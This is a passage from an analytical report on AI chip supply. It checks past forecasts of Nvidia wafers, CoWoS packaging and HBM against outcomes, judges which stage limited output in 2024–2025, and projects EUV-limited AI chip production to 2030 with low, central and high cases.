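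Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would use 535,000 wafers in 2025, at least 42% more than Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia are about 283,000 logic wafers and 377,000 CoWoS wafers, and it is not clear which type the forecast counts. Morgan Stanley made the forecast before the US restricted the H20, which may account for a little of the gap.

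Epoch AI's estimates are mostly within 10% of other analysts', but they have been further from company disclosures, which are a stricter test because they do not depend on analysts. Epoch AI's count of Blackwell chips was 15% below Jensen Huang's figure, and its first estimate for Trainium2 was 79% above Amazon's. The close match with other analysts therefore makes the estimates look more accurate than they are.

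### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some analysts have forecast chip output from packaging capacity. In 2023 TrendForce reported that the analyst Hariharan expected TSMC to make 1.8 to 1.9 million H100s that year and 4.1 to 4.2 million in 2024. Epoch AI's sales table provides a check on such forecasts because it is based on Nvidia's revenue rather than packaging capacity.

Nvidia sold only about 1.0 million H100s and H800s (the version for China) in 2023. But because sales were rising fast, many of the chips packaged that year reached customers in 2024. Applying the eight-week packaging lag raises the 2023 total to about 1.4 million, so the forecast was 30% too high. For 2024, the same method gives 4.2 million Nvidia AI chips of all kinds, or 4.5 million with the H20s that Nvidia later wrote down. The 2024 forecast was therefore between 1% and 8% too low. That is impressive for a forecast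 made a year ahead, though errors in capacity and in Nvidia's share of it may have offset each other.

In August 2024, DIGITIMES forecast that world demand for CoWoS and similar packaging would grow 113% in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC's capacity grew 84%. The two measures differ, but a model that used the demand forecast to predict output would have been about 16% too high.

### A backcast of 2025

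A backcast runs the model on a past year with only the information available beforehand. Suppose a modeller in January 2025 wants to predict how much new AI computing power the industry will add that year, compared with 2024. According to Epoch AI, the industry added 2.7 times as much in 2025 as in 2024.

The simplest version keeps everything except supply at its 2024 value. Each chip needs the same parts, and the four designers get the same share of every component. Output then grows exactly as fast as supply:

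- **Logic:** 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose from 2.50 million to 3.83 million, or 1.53-fold.
- **CoWoS:** capacity rose from about 350,000 wafers to 644,000, or 1.84-fold.
- **HBM:** the market rose from $18.4 billion to $35.1 billion, or 1.91-fold.

The CoWoS growth rate was available in advance from TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024), which reported TSMC's plan to double capacity in 2025. The logic and HBM totals date from after the event, so for those two the backcast tests the assumptions about chips and shares but not the supply forecast.

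The modeller could also have known that Nvidia was switching to Blackwell, whose design was public. By Epoch AI's measure, a B200 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s.

1. It has two logic dies, so each die provides 1.26 times as much computing power as an H100's.
2. A CoWoS wafer holds about 16 large packages instead of 28 small ones. Those 16 have the power of about 40 H100s, an improvement of 1.44 times.
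3. Blackwell needs 76 to 114 gigabytes of HBM for the power of one H100. The H100 and H200 need 80 to 141, so the example assumes no improvement.

Multiplying supply growth by these improvements gives the second prediction for each component.

| Component | Prediction with 2024's chips | Error | Prediction with Blackwell | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1.5 times | −43% | 1.9 times | −28% |
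| CoWoS | 1.8 times | −32% | 2.7 times | −2% |
| HBM | 1.9 times | −29% | 1.9 times | −29% |

The prediction from packaging is very close once the new chip is included, but this is partly luck, because Nvidia was still making older chips in 2025 and Google's TPUs have different recipes. The result also depends on the 2024 starting point. If we estimate it with a straight line between the reported capacities, we get 312,000 CoWoS wafers instead of 350,000, and the predicted growth would be 3.0 times, which is 11% too high.

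The model's output is the lowest prediction, 1.9 times, which is almost 30% too low because the model held AI's share of the components fixed. The four designers' share of HBM actually rose from 66% to 90%, and their share of logic from 7% to 10%. Using the actual shares raises both predictions to between 2.6 and 2.7 times. But Epoch AI calculates component use and computing power from the same chip counts, so predictions that use the actual shares are almost bound to be right and are not evidence that the model works.

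A careful modeller could have expected some of the change. The HBM controls were already in force, so memory that had gone to China would be available to other buyers. If the four designers had bought all the HBM in the world, memory could have supported 2.9 times as much computing power as in 2024. Logic could have expanded too, since AI used so little of it. Packaging would then have limited computing power to 2.7 times the 2024 level. A fair forecast in January 2025 was therefore 1.9 to 2.7 times, and the outcome was at the very top of that range.

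When output is counted in chips, the model's prediction is too high rather than too low. Nvidia's sales and inventories suggest about 4.5 million of its chips entered packaging in 2024 and about 6 million in 2025, assuming it sold 1.1 million in the last quarter. With 2024's package size and Nvidia's 2024 share of CoWoS, the model would have predicted 8.3 million for 2025, 38% too many. Blackwell packages are larger, so each wafer held about 16 of Nvidia's chips in 2025 instead of 24.

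In a forecast, the shares of logic and memory that go to AI should have the widest ranges. The 2027 example depends heavily on one of these, AI's 86% share of N3.

### When the evidence goes in a circle

Epoch AI's year-end CoWoS capacities for 2023 to 2026 are identical to those in Nenni's December 2024 post on the SemiWiki forum. In that post, 2025 is followed by an "e" for "estimate", and on 3 January 2025 SemiMedia (2025) also described that year's figure as a projection. So the supply figure used to judge 2025 is largely a forecast from before the year began, and comparing that forecast with Epoch AI's record would give an error of zero.

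The figure may still be right. Epoch AI also cites TrendForce for it, and an 87% increase, from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers per month, fits Jun He's statement that capacity has nearly doubled each year.

Epoch AI also checks its estimates against the customer shares in Nenni's post. The post lists 13% for Broadcom and 8% for AMD, while Epoch AI estimates 13% for Google and 8.6% for AMD. The check compares Epoch AI's chip count with someone else's view of demand, but both sets of percentages use the same total capacity, so they would still match if TSMC's actual capacity were 20% higher.

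Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide another example of a circular check. Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million of the chips in 2025, so converting that forecast back into CoWoS wafers would only recover the allocations the bank had assumed. Epoch AI's later quarterly estimates, which are based on Amazon's disclosure, add up to 1,085,000 and do support the forecast.

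### Why a busy stage may not be the limit

High use does not prove that a stage held back output. TSMC plans its packaging around its logic, so a packaging line can be full because TSMC built the right amount. Buying ahead also raises measured use. Nvidia told investors it was "ordering to secure long lead-time components". About $1 billion of the HBM counted in the last quarter of 2025 was memory Nvidia had bought but not yet packaged. Without that memory, the four designers' share would be about 88% instead of 97%.

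Low use by AI doesn't prove that a stage has spare capacity either. AI used 10% of advanced logic in 2025, but Epoch AI points out that other products filled most of the rest. Doubling AI's share would have required other buyers to give up 11% of their wafers.

Buyers' behaviour is often better evidence of which component is limiting production. More of that component would let them finish more chips (its shadow price is above zero), so we should expect them to pay extra for it, help fund new capacity or accept long waits.

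**Prices** are useful evidence, but they respond slowly to changes in supply and demand because HBM contracts usually run for a year. The August 2026 edition of TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) reports that the average HBM price dipped in 2026 and will rise sharply in 2027. Suppliers and customers agreed much of the 2026 pricing during 2025, so the dip is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage at the end of 2025. But Samsung's return as a serious competitor may have pushed prices down despite strong demand.

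Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%. Because the estimates use an assumed price for each generation of HBM, memory's growing share isn't evidence about prices and mostly reflects the greater amount of memory in new chips.

The price of the finished chip can also be a poor guide to whether packaging is scarce. SemiAnalysis said in September 2024 that Nvidia had recently cut the price of the H100, just before CoWoS use reached 98%. Customers were probably waiting for Blackwell, which needed the new CoWoS-L process, so packaging could be scarce even while the H100 got cheaper.

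Prepayments are stronger evidence because they cost the buyer money. The reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and EUV tools clearly indicate a memory shortage, but the reports date from 2026 and provide little evidence about 2025.

**Delivery times and order books** helped least in 2025, because advanced packaging and HBM production were both fully booked. TSMC's chief executive said CoWoS was "sold out through 2025 and into 2026", and SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year. In January 2025, however, Samsung expected a "temporary demand gap" for HBM because large customers were waiting for its improved product, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E* (2025). The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* adds that Samsung had struggled to meet Nvidia's requirements. Some HBM was therefore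 available in early 2025, though perhaps not the kind Nvidia wanted.

### Which stage limited output in 2024 and 2025

The percentages below are judgements based on all of this evidence. They are not results of a simulation.

| Period | Most likely limit | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1–Q3 2024 | Packaging | 65% | Little quarterly evidence on CoWoS use |
| Q4 2024 – Q1 2025 | Packaging | 85% | Capacity figures are uncertain |
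| Q2 2025 | CoWoS-L packaging | 45% | The H20 ban and the change to new chips |
| Q3–Q4 2025 | HBM | 65% | Buying ahead, and scarce CoWoS-L |

For most of 2024, Samsung still had HBM to sell to Chinese companies, which suggests that American designers were not short of memory in general. Nvidia, AMD and Google used about 82% of the year's CoWoS capacity, excluding Amazon's share. Packaging is therefore more likely than memory to have limited chip production, though the best HBM may also have been scarce.

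The evidence that packaging limited chip supply is strongest around the turn of 2025. Measured use of packaging capacity was close to 100%, TSMC said that demand exceeded supply, and at least one memory maker had a gap in its orders.

No stage clearly limited output in the second quarter of 2025. CoWoS as a whole had spare capacity, but some of it was CoWoS-S, which could not package Blackwell chips. Nvidia was also introducing the B300 and had just lost its main product for China, so output might have stalled even with unlimited parts. Separate capacity figures for CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L would help most in determining which stage, if any, was the limit.

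HBM is the most likely limit for the second half of the year, and Epoch AI agrees. The share of supply used was higher for HBM than for the other two components, and the new chips needed far more of it. But TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (February 2026) described growing inventories and supply catching up with demand. If customers were building stocks in late 2025, some of the apparent shortage reflected precautionary buying, and CoWoS-L may have been holding back Blackwell just as much.

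Logic is the easiest stage to rule out. The chance that it was the main limit in any of these periods is probably at most 10%, because AI designers more than doubled their wafer use in 2025 while total supply grew by only half.

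## Projecting supply to 2030

In March 2026, Patel estimated that the world's EUV tools could support 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030. He started with the 250 to 300 tools already in fabs and added deliveries that rise from about 70 in 2026 to 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700. He then divided that total by the three and a half tools needed per gigawatt. OpenAI's target of a gigawatt a week would use about a quarter of this capacity.

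Patel assumes that every tool is used only for AI, ignores improvements in tool speed, and counts tools that would arrive too late to help. A modeller can now correct all three.

### Rebuilding the ceiling

The first correction accounts for the delay of about a year between a tool's shipment and its first finished AI chips. Tools that ASML ships in 2030 therefore add nothing to the chips finished that year, and tools shipped evenly through 2029 add an average of half a year's work each. With Patel's deliveries, this reduces the total from 700 tool-years to about 559.

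ASML's plans have also grown. Patel forecast little more than 100 tools a year by 2030, but within four months ASML was examining an increase to about 110 in 2028. By September it was looking for ways to exceed that number, according to KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* (2026), a Reuters story. Analysts at JPMorgan who had met ASML's finance chief said that output was limited by ASML's assembly speed, not its supply chain. If so, output can rise sooner than Patel thought, because ASML can assemble tools faster without waiting for new buildings at Zeiss. But ASML's annual report had named Zeiss's capacity as a limit, so Zeiss could become the constraint again at well above 110 tools a year.

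No one has published a plan for 2029. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as seeking more capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond", so the calculation below assumes 120 tools for 2029.

| Step | Ceiling for chips finished in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Patel's 700 tools at 3.5 per GW | 200 GW |
| Count only the work done in time (559 tool-years) | 165 GW |
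| Use ASML's later plans (595 tool-years) | 176 GW |
| Raise tools shipped from 2026 on to 115 wafers an hour | 226 GW |
| Raise EUV use from 2.0 to 2.5 million passes per GW | 181 GW |
| Give half of all passes to other products | 91 GW |

From the second row on, the table uses Patel's unrounded ratio of 3.38 tools per gigawatt. The speed of 115 wafers an hour combines the earlier estimate of 107 for ASML's current model with about 125 for the NXE:3800F, which ASML expects to add capacity around 2028. The rise to 2.5 million passes roughly corresponds to DRAM going from five EUV passes per wafer to eight.

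The corrections for timing, ASML's plans, tool speed and pass counts largely offset each other, so Patel's 200 GW is still a fair estimate of what the tools could support if they all made AI chips. The last step matters most but has the least evidence behind it.

### Low, central and high cases

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA tools shipped in 2028 | 85 | 110 | 120 |
| Low-NA tools shipped in 2029 | 85 | 120 | 150 |
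| Tool-years behind chips finished in 2030 | 553 | 595 | 620 |
| Speed of tools installed by early 2026, wafers an hour | 75 | 75 | 90 |
| Speed of newer tools, wafers an hour | 90 | 115 | 130 |
| All EUV passes | 360 million | 453 million | 549 million |
| AI's share of passes | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Passes per GW | 2.8 million | 2.5 million | 2.0 million |
| **EUV ceiling** | **39 GW** | **91 GW** | **165 GW** |

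All three cases assume 65 tools in 2026 and 85 in 2027. In the low case, ASML's second 30% increase does not happen. In the high case, ASML finds the extra capacity it is looking for, and upgrades speed up the older tools. The low and high cases each combine several unfavourable or favourable assumptions, so both are less likely than the central case.

In the worked example for 2027, AI gets the 39% of EUV passes that other products don't use. Even if AI's share rose to 50% in 2030, other products would have two-thirds more passes than in that example. They would probably use them, because TSMC is expanding N2 quickly and manufacturers are using EUV for more layers of ordinary DRAM.

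The low share comes from *The Binding Constraint* (2026), a forecast by the energy data company Enverus. Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and expects about 30% by 2030. Its projection of 25 GW of AI chips in 2030 (range 18–35 GW) is far below Patel's ceiling and below even the low case here.

That projection is hard to reconcile with Patel's ratios. At 2 million passes per gigawatt, 25 GW would use 50 million passes. If that were 30% of the total, the world's tools would make only 167 million passes in 2030, about as many as the tools installed by early 2026 can make.

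Part of the gap may arise because Enverus counts the power of the chips without the rest of the server. It puts 2023 production at 1.2 GW. Nvidia's suppliers packaged roughly 1.4 million AI chips that year, and at 700 watts each, the rating of an H100, those chips alone would draw about 1 GW. Even allowing for that, the Enverus forecast looks low, since Patel put new data centre capacity in the United States at roughly 20 GW in 2026 alone.

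### What the other stages would need

The ceiling set by EUV tools is a forecast of output only if every other stage keeps up. The table shows what each case would require if wafer and memory use per gigawatt in 2030 were the same as for Rubin.

| Needed in 2030 | Low, 39 GW | Central, 91 GW | High, 165 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers a month | 179,000 | 417,000 | 756,000 |
| HBM | 4.0 billion GB | 9.4 billion GB | 17.0 billion GB |
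| CoWoS wafers a month | 97,000 | 226,000 | 410,000 |
| Data centre investment | $2.0 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $8.3 trillion |

Packaging looks manageable in the central case, since TSMC may reach 200,000 wafers per month by the end of 2027.

Logic is harder to supply, because AI alone would need about a third more wafers than TSMC's entire N3 and N2 output in the 2027 example. TSMC is building on that scale, with 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging planned in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to 张. TSMC also expects A14, the node after N2, to enter volume production in 2028 and to become bigger than N2 is now. In later generations, the chips made from each wafer may draw more power, so each gigawatt would need fewer wafers.

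Memory growth is the most doubtful requirement. The supply of HBM available for these chips would have to grow about 28% a year from 2027. If it grew only 15% a year, the rate at which SK Hynix plans to expand its total memory capacity, memory would limit output in 2030 to about 66 GW.

The outlook is more hopeful when measured in DRAM wafers. At 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, the central case needs 15.5 million for AI. If everything else still uses the 14 million assumed for 2027, the total is 29.5 million, which the industry could reach by growing 13% a year. The memory makers' plans are therefore consistent with the central case, but only if phones, PCs and other non-AI products get no additional wafers for three years. The high case would need growth of 27% a year, which is very unlikely because so few memory cleanrooms will open before 2028.

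These checks suggest that actual output will be somewhat below the central EUV ceiling and that the high case is out of reach. A reasonable forecast for 2030 is about 80 GW, with a range of 40 to 120. Reaching 120 GW would require HBM supply to grow 40% a year. At 80 GW, OpenAI's gigawatt a week would take almost two-thirds of the world's AI chips instead of a quarter.

### Getting more from EUV tools

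Faster tools are the most certain way to raise the limit, and they already account for about 20 of the central case's 91 GW. ASML (2025) expected customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of tools, because the newer model was faster. Upgrading the 275 tools installed by early 2026 from 75 to 90 wafers an hour would add another 6.5 GW to the central case. ASML's planned 330-wafer-an-hour tool will arrive in 2031, too late for this projection.

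High-NA EUV could replace three low-NA masks with one on some layers, and ASML says customers have also reported cutting process steps from about 100 to 10. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was already using high-NA tools in production to print certain layers of some PC processors, with yields matching those of low-NA tools.

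TSMC matters more for AI chips, and it plans to start using high-NA only in 2030. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production by then. High-NA also makes the largest AI dies harder to produce. A high-NA tool exposes only 26 by 16.5 mm at a time, half the area of a low-NA tool, so a die of the maximum size would need two exposures joined very precisely. TSMC's plan to move towards larger, 12-inch masks in 2031 may help.

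Memory makers might adopt high-NA sooner. If 20 high-NA tools were working in time, each exposing 75 wafers an hour and replacing three low-NA exposures with one, they would add about 7 GW to the central case. That estimate is optimistic for 2030, because ASML is shipping only four or five high-NA tools in 2026.

A completely different light source is a remote possibility. Elon Musk favours free-electron lasers, which produce light with a particle accelerator, but ASML told JPMorgan's analysts that it saw no reason to try them. Patel thinks accelerators could eventually disrupt EUV, but considers anything simple and easy to scale very unlikely by 2030.

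### Using less EUV

Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether AI companies could return to TSMC's 7 nm process, which needs only DUV lithography. He supposed that TSMC had as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm, about 150,000 wafers per month, and that each 7 nm wafer would be roughly half as useful. He thought this might add 50 or 100 GW.

That estimate is too high on Patel's own ratios. A capacity of 150,000 wafers per month is 1.8 million a year. That would be enough for 33 GW if a 7 nm wafer were as good as an N3 wafer, and about 16 GW if it were half as good. The chips would still need HBM and packaging. TSMC also has other uses for these lines, which brought in 10% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

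Patel's main objection is that older chips lose more performance than their arithmetic speed suggests. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth between racks. A model split across many weaker chips sends more of its data over the slower connections. As evidence, he says Blackwell runs some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper. But both generations use the same process family, so that gain came from better design, and Nvidia could bring some of it to a new 7 nm chip. Patel partly accepts this, and says companies may still use older nodes if computing becomes valuable enough.

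Printing more DRAM layers with DUV could save more EUV time. In the central case, DRAM uses slightly more than half of AI's EUV passes. If memory makers used repeated DUV exposures for a quarter of the DRAM layers that use EUV, the ceiling would rise from 91 to about 104 GW. Micron already makes its 1β DRAM without EUV.

The extra exposures would need more DUV tools and more floor space, which memory makers lack. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026) puts ASML's capacity for immersion DUV tools at 130 in 2026, 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028. But new fabs need DUV tools for their ordinary layers, and memory makers are currently replacing several DUV exposures with a single EUV exposure because it costs less.

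3D DRAM would change the calculation more. It stacks memory cells vertically on the wafer, so each EUV pass would produce many more bits. Patel thinks the industry will very likely adopt it, but only at the end of the decade or early in the next, and memory makers would have to replace much of the equipment in their fabs. A forecast for 2030 should leave 3D DRAM out.

### Taking capacity from phones and improving the chips

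AI can also take a larger share of the existing tools' capacity. Each additional ten percentage points of EUV passes would add 18 GW to the central case. But ten points is 45 million passes, more than the 39 million used for all N2 wafers and all non-AI N3 wafers in the 2027 example. Diverting logic capacity from phones and PCs could not free that many passes on its own, so much of the increase would have to come from ordinary DRAM.

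Analysts at SemiAnalysis differ on how much phone makers will give up. Patel said phone sales might fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Chiam and colleagues thought a fall of 10–15% was most likely for consumer devices.

Better designs get more computing from the same wafers but do not raise the number of gigawatts. Two more gains like the B200's 26% per logic die over the H100 would give 59% more computing power per unit of silicon by 2030. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years, but that includes gains from simpler arithmetic and from putting more silicon in each package. Using his figure as the gain per wafer would count the additional silicon twice.

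### Will EUV be the limit in 2030?

ASML's recent statements support Patel's view that EUV tools will become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. In October 2026, ASML said its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand. In July, Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (2026) had quoted an analyst who welcomed "easing lithography constraints".

Many new fabs will also need tools at about the same time. TSMC and the memory makers will add the most cleanroom space in 2028 and 2029, when ASML will still be expanding. JPMorgan's analysts also expect Intel to become a significant ASML customer again in 2027, and they listed Musk's planned Terafab factory as a developing customer. Musk wants Terafab to make a million wafers per month, more than any fab does today. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom within a year or two but could not quickly develop a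 process to use in it. A new cleanroom without its own source of EUV tools would make the shortage worse.

But ASML's order book may exaggerate the shortage. Chipmakers have a reason to order early when they fear a shortage, and, like TSMC's customers, they may be counting on winning the same sales. ASML has also raised its plans faster than Patel expected, and could do so again for 2029.

Memory is the strongest alternative, since HBM supply has to grow faster than its makers plan to expand overall. Memory makers seem to be catching up. Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that ASML expects its system sales for memory to grow more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic. Some of that equipment is for ordinary DRAM, but the buildings and tools can also be used for HBM.

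Demand could also stop growing first. The central case implies $4.6 trillion of data centre investment in 2030, using Patel's cost of $50 billion per gigawatt. He put spending across the supply chain in 2026 at about $1 trillion, so spending would have to grow 46% a year for four years. AI companies would have to fund this from revenue or persuade investors to pay for it. If growth slowed to 30% a year, the money would buy only 57 GW, less than either EUV or memory could support in the central case.

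On this evidence, EUV is the most likely limit in 2030, with a probability of only about 35%. The probability is about 25% each for memory and demand, and about 15% for logic cleanrooms. Packaging is unlikely to limit the whole industry because TSMC can expand it within about a year. Enverus calls packaging the main near-term bottleneck, but that is weak evidence about 2030. These probabilities are judgements, and two stages could easily be short at the same time.

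### How earlier forecasts did

Past forecasts give some idea of how wrong a projection for 2030 could be.

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's EUV capacity | 2022 | 90 tools a year by 2025 | 48 sold in 2025, including high-NA |
| Epoch AI's growth in AI chip production | 2024 | 30–100% a year to 2030 | In 2025, logic wafers grew 53%, CoWoS 84% and HBM revenue 91% |
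| *AI 2027*'s growth in AI computing | 2025 | About 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027 | New computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year |
| DIGITIMES' CoWoS capacity | 2025 | 88,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 | More than 130,000 expected by July 2026 |
| Patel's EUV output | 2026 | Slightly more than 100 tools a year by 2030 | ASML is seeking more than 110 in 2028 |

The oldest forecast was the furthest off. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reports that ASML wanted capacity for 90 EUV and 600 DUV tools by 2025, but it sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV tools that year. A modeller in 2022 who treated the capacity target as a delivery forecast would have overestimated 2025 EUV sales by almost 90%. ASML had little reason to build tools that chipmakers had not ordered. Its current plan is more reliable because customers have already placed many of the orders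 for 2028.

Growth in wafers, packaging and memory in 2025 fell within the range projected by Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), though the memory figure includes price changes. But the projection's accuracy depends on the unit used to measure supply. The number of Nvidia chips entering packaging grew by only about a third that year, near the bottom of the range, while the computing power added grew 2.7-fold, well above the top.

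The compute forecast published with *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that the world's total stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold each year, with 1.65 times as much chip production and chips 1.35 times better. The 2.5-fold figure measures new sales, so the two are only roughly comparable. So far the forecast looks about right or slightly low, even though many readers considered the scenario extreme.

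The errors tend to follow the investment cycle. ASML's 2022 target came before a slump in memory and was too high. Forecasts made early in the AI boom were mostly too low, because suppliers kept raising their plans. Today's projections for 2030 assume that the boom continues, so they could be too high, as ASML's was, which is the main reason to keep 40 GW within the range.

### Figures to watch each quarter

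Several numbers would change the projection more than ASML's tool count, which gets the most attention. The table shows how much each change would move the central EUV ceiling of 91 GW, except in the last two rows, where memory or spending would set a limit below that ceiling.

| Change | Effect | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more low-NA tools in 2028 | +2 GW | ASML's quarterly results |
| Newer tools 10 wafers an hour faster | +5 GW | ASML's comments on the wafer capacity it adds |
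| One more EUV pass per DRAM wafer | −6 GW | ASML's and memory makers' comments on EUV layers |
| 10 points more of EUV passes for AI | +18 GW | TSMC's revenue by type of product |
| HBM grows 15% a year instead of 28% | Limit of 66 GW | Memory makers' plans for HBM and new cleanrooms |
| AI investment grows 30% a year instead of 46% | Limit of 57 GW | Spending plans of the large cloud companies |

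None of these sources gives the exact input. For example, a ten-point rise in high-performance computing's share of TSMC's revenue would not mean that AI's share of EUV had risen by ten points. The trend over several quarters is more useful than any single figure.

Two scheduled announcements should narrow the range. TSMC normally gives its budget for the year in January. According to 张, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect an average of $75 billion for 2027, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. A budget near the top of these forecasts would make it more likely that cleanrooms are ready in 2029 and that EUV tools become the limit. On 10 June 2027, ASML will update its long-term outlook for investors. A figure for 2029 would be especially useful, because tools shipped after that year will come too late for chips finished in 2030.
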